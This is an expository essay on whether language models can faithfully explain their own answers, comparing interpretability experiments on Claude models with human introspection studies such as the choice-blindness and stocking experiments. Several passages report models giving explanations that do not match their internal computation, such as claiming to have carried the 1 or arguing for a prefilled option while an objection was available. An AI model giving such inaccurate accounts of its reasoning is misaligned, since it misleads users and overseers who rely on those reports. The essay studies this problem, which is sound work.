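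This result is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. More surprisingly, the same directions also carry intermediate steps that never appear in the output. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet answered 8, but it answered 6 after the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant".

They tested 90 two-step questions of this kind, using vectors for the unspoken step that they had obtained without the lens. Swapping the verbalizable part of these vectors changed the model's answer to the one for the new concept 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, but this fell to 6% when the verbalizable part was kept from changing. A model that explains "8" by saying it first thought of a spider may therefore be describing a step that it used and could put into words.

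To report an intermediate result later, a model also has to retrieve it from earlier tokens. The researchers identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that copy the lens's directions most strongly and faithfully from one position to another. They then planted a concept in the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The report came after the message, so it depended on later tokens retrieving the concept. Switching off these heads cut the rate at which the model reported the concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower it.

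### Writing in Spanish while reporting French

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish that didn't name its language. They swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question or instruction.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
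| Give the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway (it has a French sentence in it) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar for all eight passages. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in every task, including those where swapping it made no difference. So the model had the word "Spanish" available to output while it continued the passage, but it chose its next words using information about the language in some other form.

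If a user asked this model why it had continued in Spanish, it could correctly reply that it had recognized the passage as Spanish. But the representation behind that reply might have had no effect on the continuation. When a model mentions a concept that was active at the time, it may still be wrong about the concept's effect on its answer.

### Counting characters without the number

A model that continues fixed-width text has to track the length of each line. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages of this kind. In one example, Sonnet continued the text and broke the line at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When they asked for the length of a line, Sonnet answered 46, and the lens showed numbers at 20 positions. When they asked for the first letter of that number, it answered F, and the lens showed numbers at even more positions, although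 the answer didn't contain one.

They then made a swap that turned any number in the forties into the corresponding number in the sixties. The reported length became 65, close to the expected 66, and the first letter became S, but the line break stayed where it was. The pattern held across 11 passages.

The failed swap is weaker evidence here than in the language experiment. There, "Spanish" was clearly active when the model continued the passage, so changing it could have had an effect. If no number direction is active while the model is breaking lines, there is almost nothing to swap. But the model did use the length of the line, since it broke the line in about the right place, and the lens found no number there. As far as the lens can detect, the model could not have put that length into words.

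The results for grammar were similar. The researchers asked the model either to predict the next word of a passage in the past tense or to say when the events in it took place. The model predicted words that fitted the tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the question was about time.

The label a model can put into words can also change while the underlying representation stays the same. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python. "Python" became more prominent in the lens output, but the output of a separate classifier, which ignored the verbalizable part, stayed about the same. Real Python code changed the classifier's output substantially.

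### Three numbers at three depths

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. It correctly answered 49 without writing out any steps. Solving the problem in order requires computing 21, then 42, then 49.

Layer numbers here are percentages of the network's depth. At the last token of the problem, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 were all absent from the lens for the first third of the network and then rose together. At about layer 71, 21 became the top word. About eight layers later 42 replaced it, and 49 came first only in the final layers.

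To check these depths without the lens, the researchers averaged activations over many problems with the same intermediate value and used the differences between averages to replace one value with another. Replacing 21 changed the answer only around layer 71, replacing 42 only around layer 79, and replacing 49 only near the end. Under the layer-order rule, the computation at a later token could first use the finished 21 about 71% of the way up and the 42 about 79% of the way up, which leaves few layers for turning either value into an explanation.

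With Sonnet 4.5, the researchers used the lens's directions to draw a graph of the steps and tested it with swaps:

| Swap | New answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 becomes 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 becomes 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |
| 4 or 17 becomes another number | Still 49 | None of the swapped numbers reached the sum |

Substituting 63 gave different answers depending on which number it replaced, so the network was using these values in its calculation. It also seems to have merged "times 2" into a single operation, doubling, since the 2 never appeared as a separate step.

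Swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect. The network must have used both to get 21, but apparently in a form the lens can't read. The explanation "I doubled 21 and added 7" would match the graph, but nothing in the graph would help Sonnet say how it got 21.

The ordered sequence may not appear in every model. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited from outside researchers, includes a replication by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but not the arithmetic result or a result about planning rhymes. He thinks a mistake by his team or the use of a weaker model could explain both failures.

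### A question can make a result sayable

In the line-length experiment, whether the model could put the number into words depended on what the researchers asked. A correct report therefore doesn't show that the result was already in a form the model could put into words when the model used it.

This is harder to interpret for explanations because the question comes later. In the experiment on tense, the question came before the passage, so it could affect how the model processed every word. A user asks "why?" after the answer, so if the model couldn't put a result into words at the earlier tokens, it can only become able to at a later one.

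Suppose a model breaks a line after 46 characters and the user then asks how long the line is. The model could correctly answer 46, either by translating the stored length into a number or by counting the characters again, even though it could not have put that number into words when it broke the line.

The wording of the question could also put a concept into the model's activations. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had models copy a sentence after a prompt that mentioned an unrelated concept. Mentioning the concept was usually enough to bring it to the top of the lens's ranking, almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it. The question "Did you carry the 1?" might therefore make the model able to put carrying into words, whether or not it had carried anything. Nobody seems to have tested this with explanations.

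Some answers may depend very little on intermediate results that the model could put into words. The researchers suppressed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but barely changed on judging whether a text was positive or negative, answering multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a given passage. So when a user asks why a model called a review negative, the model may give reasons that were not represented in words before the user asked.

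A model can also leave out a result that it could have put into words. The researchers asked Sonnet to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then prefilled its reply with the option it had rejected. Right after the prefilled choice, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. In 88% of cases, the model still argued for that option. A reader of its argument wouldn't know that an objection had been available.

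### Back to 36 + 59

These findings suggest another reason why Haiku said it had carried the 1. The network had combined an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 5, and no single word means "a total near 92". If those steps were never in a form Haiku could put directly into words, it would have had to translate them before describing them, while the schoolbook method was already available in words. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache also connect the two findings in their commentary, but they say the evidence isn't yet sufficient.

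The evidence on arithmetic is thin partly because the lens handles small numbers badly. In one test, the researchers swapped one concept for another in prompts that asked for different facts about it, such as a country's capital or language. The answer changed as expected in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. The model may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the lens's directions for number words. When the lens finds no trace of a step in an addition, the model might still be able to put that step into words.

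Some evidence suggests that the lens can also read parts of an addition. The researchers applied it to the weights of features for two-digit sums. One feature, which is active when a sum ends in 95, takes input from both the directions for numbers ending in 5 and those for numbers near 95. This closely resembles how Haiku's two routes combined. But a model with dozens of number words slightly active is still far from being able to say "I estimated the size and worked out the last digit separately".

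### What the lens misses

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as an approximation. It has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to put the two together. They tried an extension for longer words and phrases, which let them swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. The original lens couldn't do this. But the extension sometimes showed the final answer instead of the steps before it.

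The lens also shows the active concepts only as a list. It might show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. This matters for explanations because a reason is a relation between things. A model might be ready to say every concept in a true explanation and still connect them wrongly.

Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and in the first third of the network nearly all are noise. The lower layers may contain nothing the model can put into words, or the lens may fail there. The researchers also don't know what causes a result to enter the J-space, so they can't predict which steps of a new task the model will be able to put into words.

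Nanda raises a more specific problem with the swaps. "France" and "Paris" may share a general direction for French things. Swapping "France" for another country could then change the capital directly, even if the network never used the country as a separate step. The researchers answer that swapping the intermediate concept takes effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. In Nanda's tests on Qwen, however, swapping the answer always worked better. He thinks his questions may have been so easy that they couldn't separate the two.

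### Working memory or a global workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialized processes that work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space with limited room that all of them can read from. Gurnee and colleagues argue that verbalizable representations play a similar role in language models, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

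izaktait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, a blog post, accepts that the lens shows what a model is working with but rejects the comparison. In a global workspace, parallel units compete to send information to the center, which sends the winner back to all of them for another round. A standard transformer has no such units, and within one pass information never returns to a lower layer. The post therefore prefers to call the J-space working memory, since it holds temporary results while the network processes them.

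The post is right about the architecture, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both differences. They reply that later layers can do some of what repeated rounds do in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, agree that this is possible and call the discovery a landmark. Nanda also uses the term "working memory". He is convinced that models have a space for intermediate results, but has no strong view on whether it is a global workspace.

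A more useful distinction for explanations comes from the commentary by Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They separate three increasingly strong claims: that a model can report some of its representations and reason with them, that these representations form one connected system, and that the system works as the theory describes. They find strong evidence for the first claim but not yet enough for the second. The lens selects representations that promote words, and these might otherwise have little in common.

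If a model's intermediate results don't form one system, its ability to report one kind is only weak evidence that it can report another. It might reliably report which country it used in reaching an answer but be unable to explain how it added two numbers.

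## What people can draw on when they explain an earlier choice

Someone who has just worked out 17 × 45 in their head can usually report the steps, such as multiplying 45 by 7, carrying a 3, and getting 315. Few people can say how they got from 3 + 4 to 7. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, trace the difference to attention. Whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, and they can report it for as long as it stays there. The carried 3 and the 315 pass through short-term memory because later steps need them. A person adding 3 and 4 just remembers that the answer is 7, so there is no intermediate step to report.

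### What a person keeps, and for how long

| Part of the record | How much it holds | How long it lasts | Can the person report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term memory | Perhaps four familiar patterns | Seconds, once attention moves on | Yes, directly |
| Long-term memory | A very large amount | Potentially for life | Only after retrieving it, sometimes wrongly |
| Steps inside an automatic process | Nothing | Not at all | No |

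A familiar pattern can be a single digit or something larger that the person already knows, such as a common phrase. As someone takes in new patterns, they may forget old ones. Someone who has to keep subtracting 7 from a number can forget what they previously had in mind within a few seconds.

Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing a new pattern in long-term memory takes about 8 to 10 seconds. Someone who finishes the multiplication in half a minute therefore has time to store about three patterns. The carried 3 is unlikely to be one of them, since they no longer need it once they have added it.

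Short-term memory also records a process only coarsely, in steps of a second or two. Recognizing a familiar face may take a tenth of a second or less, and the person becomes aware only of the result. Practice makes more steps automatic and can speed up a task about tenfold, but the intermediate results no longer enter short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Dean and Martin in which people learned pairs of items, often with the help of a linking item from an earlier list. A group that practiced the pairs ten more times reported significantly fewer of these links. A beginner may therefore be able to explain a step that an expert can't.

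Some of what people attend to, such as a mental image, is not in words and can be hard to describe. In a 1932 study by Smoke, 20% to 25% of successful learners' descriptions of a visual concept were defective, usually because they were too broad. Yet the people who failed to describe the concept could almost always draw two correct examples of it. They had learned something useful that their descriptions left out, although two correct drawings don't prove that they had a complete rule in mind.

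A person who no longer remembers the carried 3 can still explain the multiplication, either by redoing the calculation and getting the 3 again or by describing how schools teach multiplication. Ericsson and Simon warn that an explanation based on general knowledge may have little to do with what the person did.

### Rebuilding a memory

People need a cue to retrieve something from long-term memory, and a cue that is too general can bring back a similar event instead of the right one. This is a particular problem when someone has done nearly the same thing many times. People also fill gaps by inferring what must have happened, and Ericsson and Simon see no reason to expect them to know how limited the resulting report is.

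*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Bem and McConnell that shows how inaccurate a reconstructed memory can be. The researchers measured people's opinions on a topic and, a week later, had them write an essay arguing against their own view. The participants' opinions shifted toward the position they had defended, as tends to happen when people believe they chose freely to write such an essay. When Bem and McConnell then asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants said they had held their new opinion all along.

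A control group easily remembered its earlier opinions, so a week was not too long for people to remember what they had thought. The essay writers seem to have inferred their old opinions from their current ones, although some may have remembered their old opinions and preferred to look consistent.

Pressing someone for an answer can lead them to give a wrong one. Ericsson and Simon mention a boy who played a wheel of fortune on which patterns signaled whether he would win. He learned to predict the result, but when the experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the patterns he had seen.

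### The stockings on the right

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices without consulting any memory of how they made them. In their best-known studies, they set up tables in shops and asked passersby to judge the quality of clothing. In one study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns. In another, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People strongly favored the item furthest to the right, and almost four times as many chose the right-most stockings as the left-most.

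When the interviewers asked people why they had chosen an item, nobody mentioned its position. When they asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone said no.

People can remember a cause without knowing how it affected them. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize pairs of words, such as "ocean–moon", and later asked them to name things, such as a detergent. Memorizing the ocean pair was meant to make "Tide" more likely. Across eight such pairs, memorizing them raised the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

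When the researchers suggested that the pairs might have had an effect, about a third of the students agreed, but this was not good evidence of awareness either. For some words, nobody reported an influence, and for one word, more than twice as many students reported an influence as were estimated to have been influenced. The students remembered the pairs but apparently had no record of how the pairs had affected them.

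### Outsiders who gave the same reasons

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to mental processes such as judging and choosing. In their view, people explain their own choices much as they would explain someone else's, by considering what would plausibly cause such a choice. The explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

If so, outsiders should do just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis center. Different versions of the file included or left out four details: that the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee during her interview, and had been in a serious car accident. The researchers also told some readers that they would meet her. The readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how much each of the five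 factors had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, answered general questions, such as how much a person's attractiveness would affect their liking for her.

The researchers measured the true effect of each factor by comparing the average ratings with and without it.

| Rating | Correlation between readers' and observers' answers | Correlation between readers' answers and true effects |
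|---|---|---|
| How much they liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose answers had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects. It is common knowledge that good grades suggest intelligence. On the other three ratings, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that an accurate report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have a general description of the situation, which is close to requiring privileged access.

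The agreement between the two groups is striking, but each correlation compares group averages for only five factors. Each reader also saw only one version of the file, so the researchers couldn't measure how much the coffee had influenced any particular reader, or tell whether the readers most affected by the coffee also reported the largest effect.

### Did the shoppers get it wrong?

Some critics doubt that the shoppers in the stocking study were mistaken about their choices. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that position may not have caused the choices. The shoppers may have examined the stockings one by one from left to right and been influenced by the order instead, so a shopper who denied that position mattered might have been right. Nisbett and Wilson had considered a similar explanation, suggesting that shoppers are used to waiting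 until they have seen everything before they choose. However, no shopper is reported to have mentioned the order either.

Position also can't have decided every choice. If it had no effect, about a quarter of people would still pick the right-most of four identical pairs. So some of the people who denied that position influenced them were probably right, but neither they nor the researchers could tell which ones. Ericsson and Simon argue more generally that if an effect shows up only when researchers compare groups of people, no one in those groups could remember it, because the comparison was never part of their thinking.

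*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects that the study tests the wrong kind of knowledge. It argues that introspection is about the process of deciding, not the causes of that process. Suppose a shopper chose the last pair of stockings she touched because it seemed slightly softer. "It felt softer" would then be a true report of how she decided, even if the pairs were identical and their order had made her imagine the difference. This objection defends the shopper's honesty and perhaps her introspection, but a friend who asks why she picked that pair may well want to know what made it seem softer, which she can't explain.

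Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge some of the weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. People might also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And the studies don't rule out that people could sometimes report such processes accurately, for example if someone alerted them in advance and interrupted them partway through.

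The disagreement with Ericsson and Simon is also narrower than it looks. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and often the intermediate results of a series of mental steps. So by their account, a person could correctly report the 315 in the multiplication. But they deny that people can observe how one thing influenced another.

### Defending the rejected photograph

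In the stocking study, nobody could say for certain what any individual's real reason was. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving a reason that can't be true. The experimenter showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each, and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then usually handed over the chosen photograph, and sometimes asked the person to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected.

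People noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The researchers varied how long people could look at the faces and how similar the two faces were. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people immediately noticed no more than 27% of the switches. The overall figure rises to at most 26% when it includes people who said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed something. The researchers consider even this too high, because people who caught one switch became suspicious and watched for the next. They call the failure to notice a switch "choice blindness".

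The people who missed a switch then explained why they preferred the face they were holding. Some of their reasons fitted only this face. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose the woman in the photograph for her dark hair, which can't have been the reason. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn. These people evidently still remembered something about the original face and used it in their explanation, without noticing that it didn't match the picture. Many other reasons were too general to assign to either face.

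Three raters who didn't know which trials involved a switch scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones, so a listener could not have used the speaker's confidence to tell them apart. The two kinds were also about equally long.

The experiment shows that people can produce a convincing explanation without checking it against the choice they made moments earlier. It doesn't establish the radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, in which people usually confabulate and truthful explanations are what needs proof. When people look for reasons in the photograph they actually chose, they will often name something that did attract them. Their explanation may then be accurate even if they found the reason only afterwards.

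Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the later interviews were evidence against another explanation, that some people noticed the switch and kept quiet out of politeness. Researchers have since extended the method beyond faces. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) reports that many people in such experiments miss the switch even when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account.

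### Choosing between a hundred pairs of homes

Choosing a face takes seconds, and people rarely have to say what they are looking for. They do much better at explaining choices between options with clearly listed features. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table listed nine features of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, the participants said how much weight they had given each feature.

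The researchers worked out the real weights from the choices. In the standard model of such decisions, a person gives each home the value

*V* = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *w<sub>a</sub>* *x<sub>a</sub>*,

where *x<sub>a</sub>* says how good the home is on feature *a*, from 0 to 1, and *w<sub>a</sub>* is the weight of that feature. Suppose size has a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.415. One that scores 0.3 and 1.0 is worth 0.425, so the person narrowly prefers it.

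Many people use shortcuts instead. They may consider only which home is better on each feature, ignoring by how much. The larger home then gets the full 0.75 for size, the other gets 0.20 for its kitchen, and the preference reverses. Because different methods lead to different choices, the researchers could estimate which method each person had used. Only 40% of people fitted the standard model, but earlier studies had assumed that everyone did. That assumption may have made people's reports look less accurate than they were.

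The reported and estimated weights had an average correlation of 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. In a study of movies, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked, it was 0.57. The correlations for homes were high partly because about half of those participants had relied on a single feature and only had to name it. Without these participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

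Morris and colleagues also repeated the comparison with outside observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for more accurate answers, an incentive the participants did not have. Even so, the observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, well below the participants' 0.80 and 0.57.

These observers had much better information than the ones in the study of the job applicant, but they were still less accurate than the people they were judging. So for this kind of choice, people seem to know something about their own decisions that an outsider can't easily infer. That knowledge might come from experience rather than direct access to the process. For example, a participant might know that they hate small homes, and an observer wouldn't. The researchers doubt that this fully explains the result, because people with more experience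 of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate, and observers with a similar background to the participant had no advantage.

The result surprised specialists. The researchers described the task to 147 people working in decision science, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. The senior faculty among them predicted 0.32.

However, the task favored accurate reports in several ways. The table named every feature that could matter, and people had to look at it for at least seven seconds before each choice. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. The participants also described a policy they had followed over 100 decisions, which is easier to remember than the reason for one of them. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits the researchers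 measured explained why.

### When people's reports do well

The home study and the job applicant study are less contradictory than they seem. A person who weighs a home's size against its location has to think about both, and can remember doing so later. But a reader who likes an applicant a little more because they expect to meet may never think about the meeting while rating the applicant. The reader then has no such thought to remember, and guessing what usually makes people likable won't reveal the meeting's influence.

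When people consciously follow a rule, their reports match their behavior closely. In an experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people sorted cards and gave a reason for each placement, and the reason fitted the placement in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In another, people worked through four problems of 30 trials each and afterwards described what they had been responding to. Their descriptions fitted more than 90% of these 30-trial sequences. A reason can fit an action without having caused it, but it would be hard to describe 30 responses in a row correctly by luck.

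What people can report also depends on how they reached the solution. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to discover that they could turn a hanging cord into a pendulum, and the experimenter gave a hint by setting a cord in motion. Everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint, but those who said it had come to them in one step didn't. Ericsson and Simon suggest that when an idea leads straight to the answer, it may occupy short-term memory too briefly for the person to report it.

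They also recommend asking immediately, and asking what the person remembers thinking on that occasion. Questions about what people generally do, or what they would have done in other circumstances, encourage them to theorize rather than remember. Leading questions do too. A person who answers "yes" to "Did you use a subgoal?" may be guessing, but naming the subgoal unprompted probably means they remembered it.

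Paying attention to one's own thinking while choosing might also help, because it could bring steps into short-term memory that would otherwise leave no trace there. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) proposes a test. People tend to like things more when they have seen them before, but they don't usually mention this as a reason. If people trained to watch their own thinking began to report this influence, that would be evidence that attention can make such influences reportable.

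## Is a model better or worse placed than a person?

How well a person or model can explain an earlier choice depends on how good the record of that choice is, how much of the record they can access, and whether anything has shaped them to use it. In a model, the network's design largely determines how good the record is and how much of it later passes can access, as brain structure does in a person. Whether a model has learned to use the record depends on its training, which can change while the design stays the same.

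### Why a model might be better placed

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue that language models may be able to introspect, and may even be better at it than people. One objection they discuss is that training data gives a model no direct route to knowledge of itself. The design of a transformer suggests a separate argument that models are better placed, with four premises:

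- Earlier states persist unchanged.
- Later computation can search them by content.
- The same weights that wrote them also read them.
- Human memories fade, and people have to rebuild them.

A model has only partial access to its past computation. A key stored 5,000 tokens ago still consists of exactly the same numbers, but many systems delete part of the text, and even when they keep all of it, the lower layers at later tokens can't read what higher layers computed. A commenter on *How I stopped being sure*, a LessWrong post about models' reports of inner experience, therefore overstates this access in saying that a model's past thought process is "still fully accessible", whether the network retains it or reconstructs it.

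Even a perfect record can't contain a decision that the model never made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks some turns later which number it chose. Suppose someone plays this game many times, with the temperature at 0 until the final question and higher for the answer. The model may say 7 in one game and 3 in another, but its state was the same in both until it answered, so it can't have settled on 7 in one and 3 in the other. If the user then asks why it chose 7 at the start, any reason it gives explains a choice that didn't happen. A person who says "done" has normally picked a number. A model could do the same by writing the number in its reasoning, but otherwise it may have had only a tendency to favor some numbers.

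A model can search by content, which gives it a clear advantage in finding words. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) compared people with GPT-2 on passages of 40 to 100 words, each repeated up to three times. People saw the passages one word at a time and had to predict the next word about every 13 words. GPT-2 was nearly perfect after a single presentation, while people improved only modestly with each repetition. For one passage, the correlation between people's and GPT-2's accuracy on each word fell from 0.87 the first time through to 0.24 the second time and 0.05 the third.

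GPT-2 did this with attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. After "we're at this", for example, such a head finds the same words earlier in the text and copies "farmhouse". Even this old model was very good at recalling text this way. Finding an intermediate result is harder, because the word "why?" gives a head much less to match and the head can find the result only in its own layer's keys.

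People also read their memories with the brain that formed them, so the premise about shared weights is weaker than it looks. A model does have an advantage in that its weights stay the same during a conversation, while a brain keeps changing. Llama's advantage in explaining its own activations also suggests that familiarity with their format helps. But if a network can't put its representation of "a total near 92" into words, reading the same representation again won't enable it to.

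Human memory fades. Vaidya and colleagues cite evidence that the number of items people recall from a list falls over time *t* in proportion to *t*<sup>−*d*</sup>, where *d* is a constant. If *d* were 0.5, people would recall half as many items after four minutes as after one. Standard attention has no such decay, and when the researchers added decay to a middle layer of GPT-2, the model's predictions became more like people's. People also fill gaps in their memory with guesses, as the essay writers did when they thought they had always held their new opinion.

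However, people can report most of what they retain in short-term memory. In the concept vectors that Gurnee and colleagues tested, the part a model could readily put into words held only 6–7% of the variance. That small share can still be a lot, because the model's record is large. If about 25 concepts that the model can put into words are active at each token, a 200-token answer could leave traces of up to 5,000, many of them repeats. A person's short-term memory holds perhaps four familiar patterns. The units aren't really comparable, but models are probably not held back by the number of concepts they can put into words. The small share does matter when it leaves out the step that decided the answer, as may have happened in Haiku's addition.

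So a model has a better record of what it did than a person does, as long as nobody deletes it, but the model can reach only part of that record. None of the four premises gives any reason to think that it has learned to consult that part.

### Why a model might be worse placed

Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model can't return to an earlier step during that pass. Brains have feedback loops that also carry signals from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Someone halfway through a sum can notice that a number looks wrong and go back to the previous step.

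Within a single pass, a model's later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones, which is a real but limited difference from a person. Layer 30 can still read what layer 10 wrote in the same pass. *Introspection in LLMs* acknowledges that only a limited amount of cognition fits into a single pass, a limit people don't face, but adds that a model's cognitive processes can extend over many tokens.

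*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a model that, after an injection, first denied detecting any injected thought. It then described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", said that this was odd, and correctly reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. The model's later passes could use the word it had already written. This feedback loop runs through the text, so any reader could have noticed the same thing.

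Feedback also helps more with making a choice than with explaining it afterwards. It helps with the explanation only if it leaves something the person can remember. People can't report how they recognize a face, for example, despite the feedback in their brains.

The other part of the argument concerns what models learn from. According to *How I stopped being sure*, there used to be good reasons to dismiss what models say about their experiences, because models simulate what people say and it would be an unlikely coincidence for such different minds to have exactly the experiences people describe. The author has since become less certain, but the same reasoning applies to models' explanations of their answers, and the post cites Haiku's story about carrying the 1. Lindsey similarly says that examples of human introspection in the training data give models "a playbook for *acting* like introspective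 agents".

Imitation produces a true explanation when the model happens to work as people do. Where it works differently, imitation tends to hide the difference.

### Shiller's arguments

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* asks whether training would ever reward accurate self-reports. Derek Shiller almost certainly wrote the essay, because its author describes suggesting a control experiment to Lindsey, and Lindsey's paper thanks Shiller for inspiring one.

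Shiller considers the usual stages of training in turn. A model first learns to predict text that others wrote, and knowing about people helps with this more than knowing about itself. Developers then reward replies that users like, so it helps to know what users like. In a further stage, the model practices on problems with checkable answers, such as code and proofs. Here it learns from its own text, and it would help to notice when a line of reasoning has failed. But the model can notice that by rereading the reasoning, just as it can criticize a sentence that a user wrote.

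Lindsey suggests one way ordinary training might help after all. Stories and conversations are full of characters who say what they are thinking, so a model will predict such text better if it can represent a character's thoughts and put them into words. In a chat, that character is the assistant. However, this would train the model to report what the *character* is thinking, which may not match what the network is doing. For example, the assistant character that Haiku was writing for may well have "carried the 1", even if the network did not.

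Shiller also argues that an ability to report one kind of state needn't extend to others. An animal that benefits from telling day from night won't develop full color vision for that reason alone. Similarly, a model trained to notice when someone has copied the residual stream from one position to the next would probably become good at it, but its attention heads would extract only what that task required. The results of *Looking Inward* fit this argument. Training models to predict their own behavior worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones and on tasks unlike the training examples.

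Even a model that could introspect might not use what it learned when it wrote "I". Almost every "I" in its training text referred to somebody else. Shiller asks readers to imagine predicting how a Reddit thread continues after a user has typed "When I try to examine my visual perception, I". Readers' own introspection would help them little, and only because they and the user are both human. For a network, continuing a conversation between a user and an assistant is much like continuing that thread. If the network doesn't connect its own processing with the assistant, any self-knowledge it has may never affect what the assistant says.

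Models treat an answer differently if it is labeled as theirs. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model that could see its original answer was biased toward keeping it. When the researchers said the answer came from another model of similar size, they no longer observed this bias. But this doesn't refute Shiller, because a network that was good at predicting dialogue would make any character defend its earlier answer, whether or not it connected that character with its own activations. Lindsey also considers it an open question whether models link certain internal states to the assistant in particular.

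Shiller offers simpler explanations for several experimental successes too:

- People who post nonsense online often follow it with an excuse, such as that the cat stepped on the keyboard. A good text predictor therefore keeps track of what would have made sense, and it saves effort to look up an earlier expectation instead of computing it again. This could explain why a model disowns the word "bread", without any knowledge of itself.
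- If you pinch someone after asking whether they feel pain, "ouch" isn't a considered answer to your question. Similarly, a model pushed toward tomatoes might say "yes, I detect a thought" because that gives it a chance to mention tomatoes.
- A model can say what Spider-Man values and also predict how he would answer the Green Goblin, using a single description of Spider-Man for both. A model trained to take risks might describe itself as a risk-taker in the same way, from a description of the assistant.

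The suggestion about tomatoes led Lindsey to run a control experiment in which the prompt let a model that detected nothing talk about any concept. The model could then mention the injected concept without claiming to have detected it, but Claude Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, compared with about 20% before. The other two explanations remain possible. But the one about expectations isn't a problem for someone who only wants a true explanation, because a model that looks up an earlier expectation is using its stored state.

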